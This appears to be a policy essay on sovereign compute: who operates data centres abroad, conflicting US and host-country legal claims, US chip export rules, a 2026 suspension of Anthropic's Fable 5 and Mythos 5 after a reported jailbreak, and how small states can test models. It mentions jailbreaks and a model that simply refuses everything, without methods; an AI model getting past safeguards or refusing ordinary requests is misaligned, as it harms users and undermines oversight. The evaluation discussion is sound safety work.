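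*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines the companies behind 775 data centre projects outside the United States. The team searched 193 countries and found projects in 123. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. Researchers then read the news articles, government announcements and industry reports themselves and recorded more than 20 facts about each project. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

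The study counts a company as an operator if it runs the data centre or provides cloud services from it, but not if it only lends money or sells hardware. Hardly any projects disclose their number of chips, so the team used announced investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. That investment totals $360 billion, some of it for data centres not yet built at the time.

| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
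|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | negligible | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five of the projects, but theirs tend to be bigger. Companies from the host country account for only 11% of the investment. Much of the money went into data centres that foreign companies run, even if many of these countries built them to gain independence.

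Richardson and colleagues could not name an operator for 53% of the projects, which carry 36% of the investment (bottom row). This is a serious weakness, because the American share of investment could be anywhere from 48%, if none of these projects had an American operator, to 84%, if all of them did. The researchers suggest that the true American share for existing data centres may be above 48%, because American companies account for about 75% of the investment with a known operator.

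The lower end seems more likely because the team started from a list of well-known cloud companies and treated them as operators by default, before checking each case by hand. Amazon or Microsoft is easy to recognise in a press report, while a local telecoms company that runs its own servers may never appear in one. Asking about partnerships with large companies probably also turned up more American projects. The share for Chinese companies is likely too low because little information about projects in China is public.

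The study also combines its result with an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research company, that 54% of the world's computing capacity is on American soil. If American companies run 48% of the other 46%, the US government could claim authority over

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

or 76% of the world's compute. Using the 56% for AI projects gives 80%. This is a rough sum. It applies a share of announced investment, planned sites included, to a measure of capacity. More importantly, it estimates how much compute the United States could make a legal claim to, which is a good deal more than it could control.

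Still, the pattern varies a lot between countries. The team found American but no Chinese operators in 26 countries, and the reverse in eight, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa each had more than $10 billion in projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Even these projects were linked to the United States through chips, since every AI project that disclosed its GPUs used American designs.

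A government could respond by insisting on domestic operators, but it may then get a worse data centre or none. About 12% of the projects reportedly had problems such as delays, cancellations or a lack of customers. Common causes included local politics, regulation, and shortages of money, energy, skilled people and chips. Russia had the highest rate of problems, at 36%. The Netherlands and Ireland were also above average, so poverty does not fully explain the problems, although the countries with the worst conditions may be missing from these figures because they never attracted a project.

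### One data order and two governments

Two principles of international law allow both the host state and the company's home state to claim authority over the same data centre. The territorial principle lets a state regulate what happens on its soil, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Lawyers have long dealt with this overlap, but cloud computing makes it common because a company can remotely carry out an order about a machine on another continent.

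Suppose the cloud company in Marenia, the invented state with a foreign-run data centre, is American. A small AI firm rents machines in the data centre. US investigators suspect the firm of using a model to break into American banks, and they want its stored logs.

1. The investigators obtain a warrant under the CLOUD Act and serve it on the cloud company's American head office. They don't need to send anyone to Marenia or ask its government.
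2. The company checks whether it can retrieve the logs. If it holds the encryption keys, an engineer in the United States may be able to copy them the same day. If only the AI firm has the keys, the company can hand over the files but nobody can read them.
3. Marenia's law forbids companies to send such records abroad without permission from a local court. The cloud company now has to break one country's law to obey the other's, unless it can persuade the American court to narrow the order or the Marenian court to allow the transfer.
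4. If neither court gives way, the company compares the penalties. The United States can punish its head office and executives. Marenia can fine the local branch or close the data centre, but its own ministries run on those machines.
5. The two governments may settle the matter between themselves, through an existing agreement or a new one. If the firm's customers live in a third country, that government may want a say as well.

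Marenia is in the weaker position in this case. According to Richardson and colleagues, whether a legal claim turns into control depends on the power to enforce it, the company's cooperation, and international agreements. The United States is ahead on the first two. Marenia's best hope is to negotiate an agreement between the two governments, though it has to do so as the smaller party.

Marenia's police might also want the same logs. They can walk into the building, but they would find thousands of machines with encrypted disks, and the logs might by then be in another country. Without the company's help, they would probably need to ask American authorities for assistance. Yet if Marenia wanted to stop the AI firm's work altogether, it could order the company to shut down the machines and, if that failed, cut the power. Control over its territory therefore gives a host country a crude but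 dependable way to stop a computation, though it is much less dependable for finding out what the computation is.

That difference matters for AI rules because an audit before training requires knowledge of the code, the data and the size of the run, which the operator is best placed to collect. Richardson and colleagues suggest that governments could use operators to keep records, verify developers' promises and enforce rules. A host could also require this of a foreign company as a condition of its licence. But if the company's home government told it to keep some of the records secret, the host would be back at step 3.

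In June 2025, Microsoft's French subsidiary told the French Senate under oath that it could not guarantee the protection of data in France from US authorities, according to the newsletter *Sovereign Compute*. The testimony shows that the company considers the legal risk real, but not how often US authorities use their power to obtain such data. For most countries, the more pressing danger may be an interruption of service. Another newsletter, *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, describes a 2026 US order restricting access to American AI models that reportedly extended to Britain's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating them.

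American law applies abroad, and China's National Intelligence Law may too, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out. A country that replaces an American cloud company with a Chinese one changes which foreign government can make a legal claim.

### Sovereignty as a product

Cloud and chip companies now sell products meant to address these worries. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* describes how Nvidia offers governments the hardware for what it calls "AI factories", with projects from Denmark to Thailand and New Zealand. Cloud companies offer "sovereign" clouds, typically promising to keep data in the country, encrypt it and put some of the organisation under local control. Other companies sell language models for a particular country.

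Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed AI sovereignty products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that these products can increase domestic control over computing infrastructure, data and how models run locally, but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

How much a product helps depends on which of the three levels it changes. Keeping data in the country adds to what is on the territory but does not change the company's nationality. The Microsoft testimony concerned this situation, since it covered data in an offering that the company marketed in France as sovereign. Encryption helps more if only the customer has the keys, because a cloud company ordered to hand over files can then provide only unreadable ones. This protection is limited for AI work, which is mostly computation, because computers normally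 have to decrypt data to work on it. If a local company owned and ran the data centre, the foreign government would lose its direct power over the operator, but the company would still buy American chips, and perhaps American software and repairs.

Lehdonvirta adds in Aalto University's *Cloud empires* that a supplier might stop providing the extra service that made the cloud sovereign. Whoever can withdraw that protection still has some power over the customer, even if they never use it. A government can reduce the risk with a long contract, but it can't easily enforce one against a company whose home state has ordered it to stop providing the service.

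Governments have started to write their own definitions of sovereignty instead of accepting the sellers'. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers, with stricter demands for European ownership and location as the work becomes more sensitive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*. This lets buyers match the protection to the risk, so a tax authority might need a European-owned provider while a weather service might accept an American one. But the approach only works where domestic companies can do the job, and in the second census European companies ran 6 of the 132 regions with AI chips.

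Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, worry that companies will come to define the word. They separate four things that governments have meant by sovereignty:

- control over what crosses the border
- effective authority inside it
- freedom from outside authority
- recognition by other states

A cloud that keeps data in the country offers the first of these. It may not limit outside authority, which was Marenia's problem with the American warrant. Recognition is more interesting for a country that wants a voice. Yew and colleagues read investments such as Canada's sovereign compute strategy partly as a signal that the country is a serious technological power. If other governments accept that signal, they might listen to a country that hosts a data centre even when a foreign company controls the machines.

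Yew and colleagues mainly compare sovereign AI contracts to oil concessions. In the early and middle twentieth century, American and British companies signed concessions with Middle Eastern governments that gave the companies exclusive rights to land. The governments had formal sovereignty over the territory, but the companies controlled production. Many producing countries later took over their oil industries, and by 1973 they were coordinating production policy, which alarmed Western governments. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk that a government buying sovereign AI gets the "sovereign" label while the company keeps the technology. They recommend measuring how much technology passes to the buyer and tracing what happens to the buyer's data.

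The comparison is a useful warning about contracts, but it gives much less reason to expect that hosts will one day take control. Yew and colleagues point out that oil companies came to buy something the host already had, whereas AI companies come to sell. Oil also stays where it is, and a country that seized an oil field could hire engineers to pump a resource that the world would want for decades. The machines in a seized data centre would lose much of their value in a few years, and the country would have no assurance of replacements or software updates. The owner could delete the models remotely before the authorities arrived, and other customers could move their work to another region.

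Lehdonvirta also compares computing power to oil, but reaches a different conclusion. He told the *New York Times*, in remarks that ITPro quotes, that countries producing computing power could gain the kind of oversized influence that oil producers have had. That seems plausible for the United States, which has the sites, the companies and most of the chip designers. It is doubtful for a country that only hosts the computers. Such a country can offer land, permits and electricity, and its bargaining power depends on how hard these are to find elsewhere. When power is scarce, as it is in many places now, a host with plenty of it could negotiate a good deal before construction starts. Once the company has spent money on the building, the host has some leverage over the company, but the company can still put its next generation of chips in another country.

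Most countries have little hope of passing all three levels, and Brookings (2026) recommends that they aim for "managed interdependence" instead. A government would list its dependencies at each layer, from minerals and energy to chips, data and models, and decide which ones it can realistically reduce. It would also use a mix of suppliers and common technical standards so that it can switch suppliers. This advice suits cloud companies that don't want to lose foreign customers to those customers' domestic providers, but it is still sensible for a country like Marenia, which could rent from two cloud companies of different nationalities and keep copies of its ministries' files with both. However, switching is easiest for cloud services and hardest for chips, for which only the United States and China have their own suppliers.

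## Who is trusted with advanced chips and models

Even if a government spreads its files across two cloud companies, both probably run on American chips. To get more of those chips or use the strongest American models, the government may need permission from the United States. The bargaining argument for compute assumes that a supplier state will cut customers off. In 2025 and 2026 the United States tightened, dropped and rewrote its rules on chip exports, and for 18 days in June 2026 it barred foreigners from two of the most capable AI models.

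### Two meanings of "trusted"

Supplier states and the public want different things from a data centre before they trust it.

A supplier state trusts a facility if it is willing to let advanced technology go there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, used the word this way in its 2024 rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, which let data centres in certain countries become "preapproved trusted end users". An approved centre could receive American chips under one general authorisation, without a separate licence for each shipment. It had to meet high standards of physical security and cybersecurity, according to *Export License Exception Expanded*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

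A region's own people and regulators trust a facility if they have good reason to rely on it. For data centres that serve US federal agencies, the White House's *Implementation Guidance for the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act* (2025) calls for computing that is secure and "highly available", so that officials can always reach federal information. A regulator elsewhere would probably also want the right to inspect the facility, a record of its failures, and some assurance that nobody abroad can stop the service.

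The two overlap on security, since a thief who can steal chips can probably steal patient records too. Otherwise they can come apart completely. Take two data centres in Marenia, the invented state with a foreign-run site:

- An American company owns the first. It has guards, strict access controls and full records on its customers, so US officials are happy to let it have chips. But the company refuses to show Marenia's regulator its incident reports, and an order from Washington could halt the service overnight.
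- A group of Marenian hospitals owns the second. The regulator inspects it every year, and patients can take complaints to a local court. It also rents a large block of spare machines to a Chinese AI company, so US officials may refuse it more chips.

Better security would not help either the American company or the hospitals. The company would have to accept local inspection, and the hospitals would have to give up a customer.

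### Why a supplier restricts access

American officials give three main reasons for limiting who gets advanced chips and models: diversion, theft and misuse.

Diversion means that chips sold to a permitted buyer end up with a forbidden one. The best-known recent case is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company under suspicion of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Controls on physical shipments do not cover these rentals because the chips stay where they are, yet the customer can train the same model as if it owned them.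 Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told the House that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the US restrictions.

Theft matters most for model weights because anyone who copies these files has the model permanently, without the developer's filters and monitoring. A developer that stores weights in a foreign data centre relies on that centre's staff and physical security to protect them.

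Misuse concerns what a model can do for a user with ordinary access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited an early version of its Mythos model to about 200 organisations after the model found thousands of software vulnerabilities. The Trump administration fears that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could exploit such models, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). But network defenders need to find the same flaws, preferably before attackers do, so a ban on foreign users also takes a tool away from foreign defenders.

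The risks of theft, misuse and diversion support different rules. The risk of theft justifies requiring good security at every data centre, whoever owns it, and the risk of misuse justifies checking users. Only the risk of diversion gives much reason to treat whole countries differently, because some have better customs checks and company registers than others.

### Chip rules from January 2025 to November 2026

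The United States began restricting advanced AI chips in October 2022. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply them to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to Singapore, the United Arab Emirates or Malaysia, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule, set out in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have created worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and new controls on the weights of some closed models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures would get the best American models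 and the large chip clusters needed to train such models.

Fewer than 20 places were in the favoured group. JD Supra's list includes Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten of the 27 EU countries, but none in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. Buyers using the easiest route had to promise not to pass the chips outside the group, including by renting them out over the internet. For other countries, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set allocations of processing power.

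Most of this never took effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime it was unclear which parts of the old rule still applied, so BIS (2026) issued guidance on 31 May 2026 explaining that the pause in enforcement did not cover Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been getting high-end processors through their operations in countries like Malaysia.

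The fullest account of the new rule, which came into force on 19 November 2026, is the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS judges to "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS decides these licences case by case. The Megaspeed affair makes it easy to see why Singapore and Malaysia are on the list, but it has no obvious connection with Brazil.

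Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, as long as the exporter reports the sale. If Marenia were on the list, two identical data centres there could get different treatment. One with an American parent could take delivery without a licence, while one owned by a German cloud company would have to apply for one, as would local hospitals.

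One sensible argument for this is that a promise from an American parent company is easier to enforce, because US authorities can fine or prosecute it much more easily than a hospital group in Marenia. But a company's nationality is a poor guide to how carefully it checks its customers. The new rule also abolishes the 2024 data-centre approval programme, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*. That programme let a well-run foreign data centre earn trusted status in advance through its own conduct. A Marenian owner must now make its case for each licence, however good its security, because it has no American parent.

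The treatment of China makes the five countries' position look odder still. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. This followed President Trump's promise to allow sales to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenues, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The revenue share is hard to explain as a security measure. On paper, a Malaysian-owned company that wants H200s now faces the same kind of review as a company in China, even though the Malaysian controls are meant to keep chips out of China. The Malaysian company is still better off with newer chips, which the United States doesn't sell to China at all.

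### How much computing power triggers the data-centre control

The November rule contains a separate control that applies worldwide. Sellers need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, a group of more than 20 that includes China, Iran and North Korea. As before, a company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. According to Morrison Foerster, this control has no general exemption for American owners, unlike the five-country requirement.

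"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. TechPowerUp gives a rating of about 15,800 for Nvidia's H100, so the threshold works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

TechPowerUp rounds this to 750, which it says equals about 330 of the newer B200s. At 72 GPUs per rack, 330 B200s would fill fewer than five racks.

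That is tiny by the standards of frontier AI. An H100 is rated at about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 760 of them running at that speed without a break would need about 21 years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that went into Grok 4. The Diffusion Rule set a much higher threshold for buyers in favoured countries. They always had to promise not to pass chips on, but they had to show BIS the promise before the first shipment only if the order exceeded 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

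A low threshold can help enforcement by making it harder for a company to put together a large training run from many small rentals, and by covering smaller jobs such as refining an existing model. The rule also adds up the compute in "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as if they were a single site. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the machines for Chinese customers separate from the rest, and expects industry to comment on the counting method.

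The control still applies after the chips are sold. A data centre that buys them for local banks needs a licence if it later rents a thousand to a Chinese AI company. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get one or "face future export restrictions". The only exempt use is commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos. Systems that generate text, images or code don't qualify, according to TechPowerUp.

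To comply, operators must identify their customers and those customers' owners. Unless the host government demands the same records, American officials may know more than local officials about who uses the machines in Kuala Lumpur.

### What the chip rules show about bargaining power

Morrison Foerster notes that BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. This fits the idea that foreign buyers have bargaining power when they complain together, but BIS may well have dropped the rule without their complaints, since a new president had taken office and American chip companies also wanted the foreign sales.

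The five countries had no such opening in November 2026. Johnson explains that BIS used a procedure that let it skip the usual advance notice and comment, so the public could comment only once the rule was in force. The morning after the announcement, two Singapore ministries said they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that a government spokesperson called Singapore "a trusted international business hub, underpinned by a strong rule of law" and said that it was in contact with US authorities. Singapore was on the list even though few governments have a better claim to that description.

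The five may not have been the rule's main audience, and if Washington was bargaining with anyone, it was probably Beijing. The Trump administration issued the rule just as the president left for a meeting with Xi Jinping, and while the Commerce Department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The official statement from BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting.

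Hosting data centres did not protect these countries either. For Malaysia and Singapore it was probably part of the problem, since the US government was worried about Chinese companies renting machines there. This suggests that attracting more machines does not by itself give a country leverage over the chip supplier. A large data-centre industry also gives the supplier leverage over the country, because a country with billions of dollars' worth of chips has more to lose when it can't buy the next generation.

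Control over a step in the supply chain might explain membership better. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which supply the essential lithography machines, logic chips and memory, were all in the favoured group of 2025. But the group also included Norway and New Zealand, which control no comparable step, and excluded Poland, a NATO ally. Supply-chain power and close political ties probably both counted, but we can't tell from the list alone how much each did.

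The five countries still have some leverage over the terms of supply. American officials can't easily catch smugglers in Johor or Jakarta without help from local customs and police, and a government could offer that help in exchange for quicker licences. BIS also says the United States is "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology", which gives it a reason not to drive buyers towards Huawei. For now, the threat of switching to Huawei is weak, because American companies supply almost all the accelerators in the world's public clouds. The five countries would still have to turn this leverage into influence over the rules for frontier AI.

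### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Even the strictest of these chip rules gave existing data centres 90 days, but the US government cut off access to two AI models in a single evening.

In June 2026, Anthropic offered its most capable system in two forms: Mythos 5, for selected organisations, and Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities but more safeguards and was open to the general public. Canada's government had received access to Mythos only that month (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*).

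- **12 June:** At 5:21 in the afternoon, Washington time, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that this included its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for all customers, Americans included.
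- **By 19 June:** Some early testers still had a preview version of Mythos, Constantin reported, among them the American companies Cisco and Dragos. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had lost its access.
- **26 June:** The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions. The same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and would limit it to vetted partners.
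- **30 June:** The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 came back for users worldwide, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It also argued that no developer can currently make a model impossible to jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

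Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. But the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so foreign customers could not judge whether the danger justified the order. The scope of the order is also hard to defend on security grounds alone, because an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, yet the ban covered Canadian officials, European cyber defenders and Anthropic's own engineers. The order reportedly also reached Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

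The terms of the return were a matter between the US government and an American company. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, lists what Anthropic promised:

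- It will give federal authorities its frontier models before release, so that they can test them for weaknesses.
- It will assign research teams to work on the government's security priorities.
- It will work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them.

Foreign users regained access to Fable 5 with no conditions specific to them, and their governments had no formal part in the deal. But after the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the US government on extending access to Mythos 5 beyond the first American organisations, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Lifting the controls therefore did not settle whether a foreign body like ENISA would get access to Mythos 5.

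### Dependence on foreign models

Rieger reports that Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere competes with Anthropic, so he had a commercial interest in raising the alarm, but it is difficult to disagree with him. A suspension also affects much more than chatbots. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies may have to find and block every internal tool or automated agent that sends requests to the restricted model. For example, a ministry that had built its fraud checks on Fable 5 would have lost them when access was suspended on a Friday evening.

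Owning a data centre would not have helped the ministry, because Anthropic doesn't release the weights of these models. The ministry could have switched to an open-weight model on local machines, though quality would probably have dropped. So owning all its hardware protects a country against only one of the two kinds of cut-off.

Someone who takes the security case seriously could answer that the power to cut off access is necessary. If a model turns out to be dangerous, somebody has to be able to stop it quickly, and a guarantee of uninterrupted foreign access would get in the way. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process, set in law and based on technical facts. In Constellation Research's view, the US approval of frontier models lacked any set process. A process like the one Anthropic wants would also address much of the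 foreign complaint. Published criteria, a notice period for less urgent cases and an exemption for allied testing bodies would leave the emergency power intact.

The suspension seems to have been short partly because it also cut off American customers and hurt the revenue of a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. American users, Anthropic and its investors all wanted it to end, and foreigners benefited from their pressure. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality reliably, it could have kept serving Americans, and far fewer people in Washington would have been in a hurry to end the suspension. Mythos 5 returned to selected American organisations on 26 June, which is a small example of how that might look. Better identity checks help against misuse, but they would also make it easier to cut off only foreign customers.

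The EU's AI Act binds foreign companies, but the EU's cybersecurity agency still lost access to a tool for finding flaws in European networks. The EU can't easily force companies to sell something that their home government has forbidden them to export. Its position is therefore the hardest to reconcile with the view that influence comes from markets.

The chip rules and the June order show that Washington can stop supplies quickly and without asking, and a delegate from a dependent country has good reason to keep that in mind. But the United States did not use either one to win a dispute over AI rules, which is the threat usually meant in the bargaining argument. Its stated reasons were diversion and misuse, and neither the chip rules nor the letter to Anthropic contained a demand that Malaysia or the EU change its negotiating position. It is much harder to establish whether Washington's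 ability to stop supplies has changed anyone's vote or proposal.

The conditions for regaining access show the influence on rules more clearly. Data centres abroad now have to investigate their customers to an American standard. Anthropic will give its frontier models to American federal testers before release. A few American companies are to develop the jailbreak scale with their government. The scale could become the usual way to decide how dangerous a flaw is, and Anthropic hopes the arrangement will offer "the beginning of a template for effective global coordination". A country that wanted the scale to count failures in Swahili or Bengali would have to persuade those companies to add them, with test results showing that the failures were real.

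## Computing power and model access as means of testing AI

Test results of that kind come from evaluations, which are systematic tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Testing a model takes far less compute than making one, and some of the most useful evidence about frontier models takes none. Most countries could therefore contribute evidence without first obtaining machines, although Connerly, in her report on the Duke event, counts governments without affordable compute among those that cannot test or audit AI systems.

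### The steps of an evaluation

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that nine government bodies ran together in ten languages. A small test follows much the same steps. Suppose Velland, the invented state that has testers but no data centre, wants to know whether a popular chatbot would help criminals write scam messages in Velland's two languages.

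1. Choose a risk. The team decides which harm to look for and what counts as a bad answer. This takes no compute and no access to the model, but it does take people who know how local scams work, such as police officers and bank fraud staff.
2. Write the tasks in each language. Some should be harmless requests, to catch a model that simply refuses everything. Software can do a first translation, but native speakers have to correct it. Canadian testers in the joint exercise found that machine translations into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin and needed a great deal of editing.
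3. Obtain the model. The team opens an account, negotiates an agreement with the developer or downloads the weights. An account takes minutes, a download takes storage and a good connection, and an agreement takes officials whom the developer has some reason to listen to.
4. Run the model many times. It may answer the same question differently each time because it picks its words partly at random. This step uses nearly all the compute, which can belong to the developer, a cloud company or the team itself. One or two engineers can manage it with free software such as Moonshot, the toolkit that Singapore's institute used.
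5. Grade the answers. A second model can sort them first for little money, but people who speak the language need to check its work.
6. Report the results, with enough detail for others to repeat the test but not enough to teach a scammer. This takes no compute. If the developer granted special access, it may also want to approve the text.

The number of tasks limits what a test can show. If a model answers acceptably a proportion p of the time, and the team sets n tasks, chance alone can move the score up or down by roughly

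2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 100 tasks and a true success rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so a score of 80% in one language and 75% in the other would be weak evidence of a difference. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. The extra runs take little computing power, but the translators and graders have four times as much work.

### Three levels of access

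What Velland can find out depends heavily on how it obtains the model.

| | Public interface | Deeper access from the developer | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the compute | The developer | Usually the developer | The testers |
| What testers can examine | The product as customers get it, safeguards included | Whatever the agreement covers, such as unreleased models, internal documents and staff | The model's internal calculations, and its behaviour after retraining |
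| What stays hidden | How the model reached its answer, and models not yet on sale | Anything the developer withholds | Filters and monitoring that the developer runs around its own service |
| Who can end it | The developer or its government | The developer or its government | Nobody, once the testers have a copy |

A public interface is good enough for many questions, including Velland's question about scam messages, because scammers would use the same interface. However, the developer can change the model without notice, so a team that repeats its test six months later may be testing a different model. The developer may also close an account that sends hundreds of suspicious requests, or the developer's government may end access altogether, as in June 2026.

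Deeper access varies widely, and at its fullest it places outside evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, now has a team with access like an employee's. The six team members have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators in this position can observe how a model develops during training and question the people who build it. Evaluators limited to a chat window cannot learn these things, however much computing power they have.

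### What the computing costs

Testers who download a model have to supply their own chips. Take an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. The memory these need, in bytes, is

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

This comes to 500 gigabytes (GB) at 4 bits per parameter and 1,000 GB at 8 bits. On accelerators with 80 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's H100, the weights alone take up at least 7 chips at 4 bits or 13 at 8 bits. The chips also need room for the text of each conversation in progress. Servers commonly hold eight chips, so the team would want one server for the 4-bit version and two for the 8-bit one. Storing a model's parameters in fewer bits can change its answers slightly, so the team should test whichever version people in Velland actually run.

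Eight H100s working for a week at their full rated speed of 990 trillion operations a second would perform

8 × 990 × 10¹² × 604,800 ≈ 4.8 × 10²¹ operations

Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 100,000 times as many as a week of testing on a single server. A university could own such a server, and a ministry could rent one abroad for the week.

With a paid interface, the team needs no accelerators at all. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages somewhat less than one English word. The bill is

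tasks × languages × repeats × tokens per answer × price per token

The joint exercise's full prompt set had 699 tasks, and the exercise covered ten languages. A team that gave a model every task five times in each language would collect 34,950 answers. If each question and answer together took 1,500 tokens, the total would be about 52 million tokens. Prices differ between models and change often, but at an assumed flat price of $50 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $2,600. Using a second model to grade them would bring the total to perhaps $5,200.

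For comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Okolo and Raji cite an older forecast that training costs would reach $1 billion by 2027. Ee and Kraprayoon (2025) write in a Brookings analysis, *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, that a training run can already cost billions. At $500 million, developing the model would cost about 100,000 times as much as this test.

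Human graders would cost more than the tokens. Reading all 34,950 answers at two minutes each would take 1,165 hours, or about 29 40-hour weeks, divided among speakers of ten languages. A team could save most of that time by having people read only a sample, but it would first need to know how far to trust the grading model in each language.

Some tests are much more expensive. To find out whether an agent can carry out an entire fraud, testers have to let it work for hours, and each attempt may use a million tokens. Running a hundred such tasks in ten languages, with five repeats, would take 5 billion tokens and cost $250,000 at the same assumed price. That is a lot of money for a small institute, though a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier data centre. Many of these tasks also require someone to build a safe imitation of a bank or phone network for the agent to attack.

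### Open weights as a substitute

University researchers in rich countries have already faced a version of this problem. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined some 650 notable AI models in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Among the models that used the most compute for their time, academic laboratories made around 65% in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, industrial laboratories built 16 on their own, and universities built one.

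Besiroglu and colleagues worried that scrutiny would decline as the universities' share shrank. Academics can criticise a company's product without risking their jobs, and they have less reason to hide bad results. In a sample of papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, all-industry teams were also about 32 percentage points less likely than all-academic teams to publish their code.

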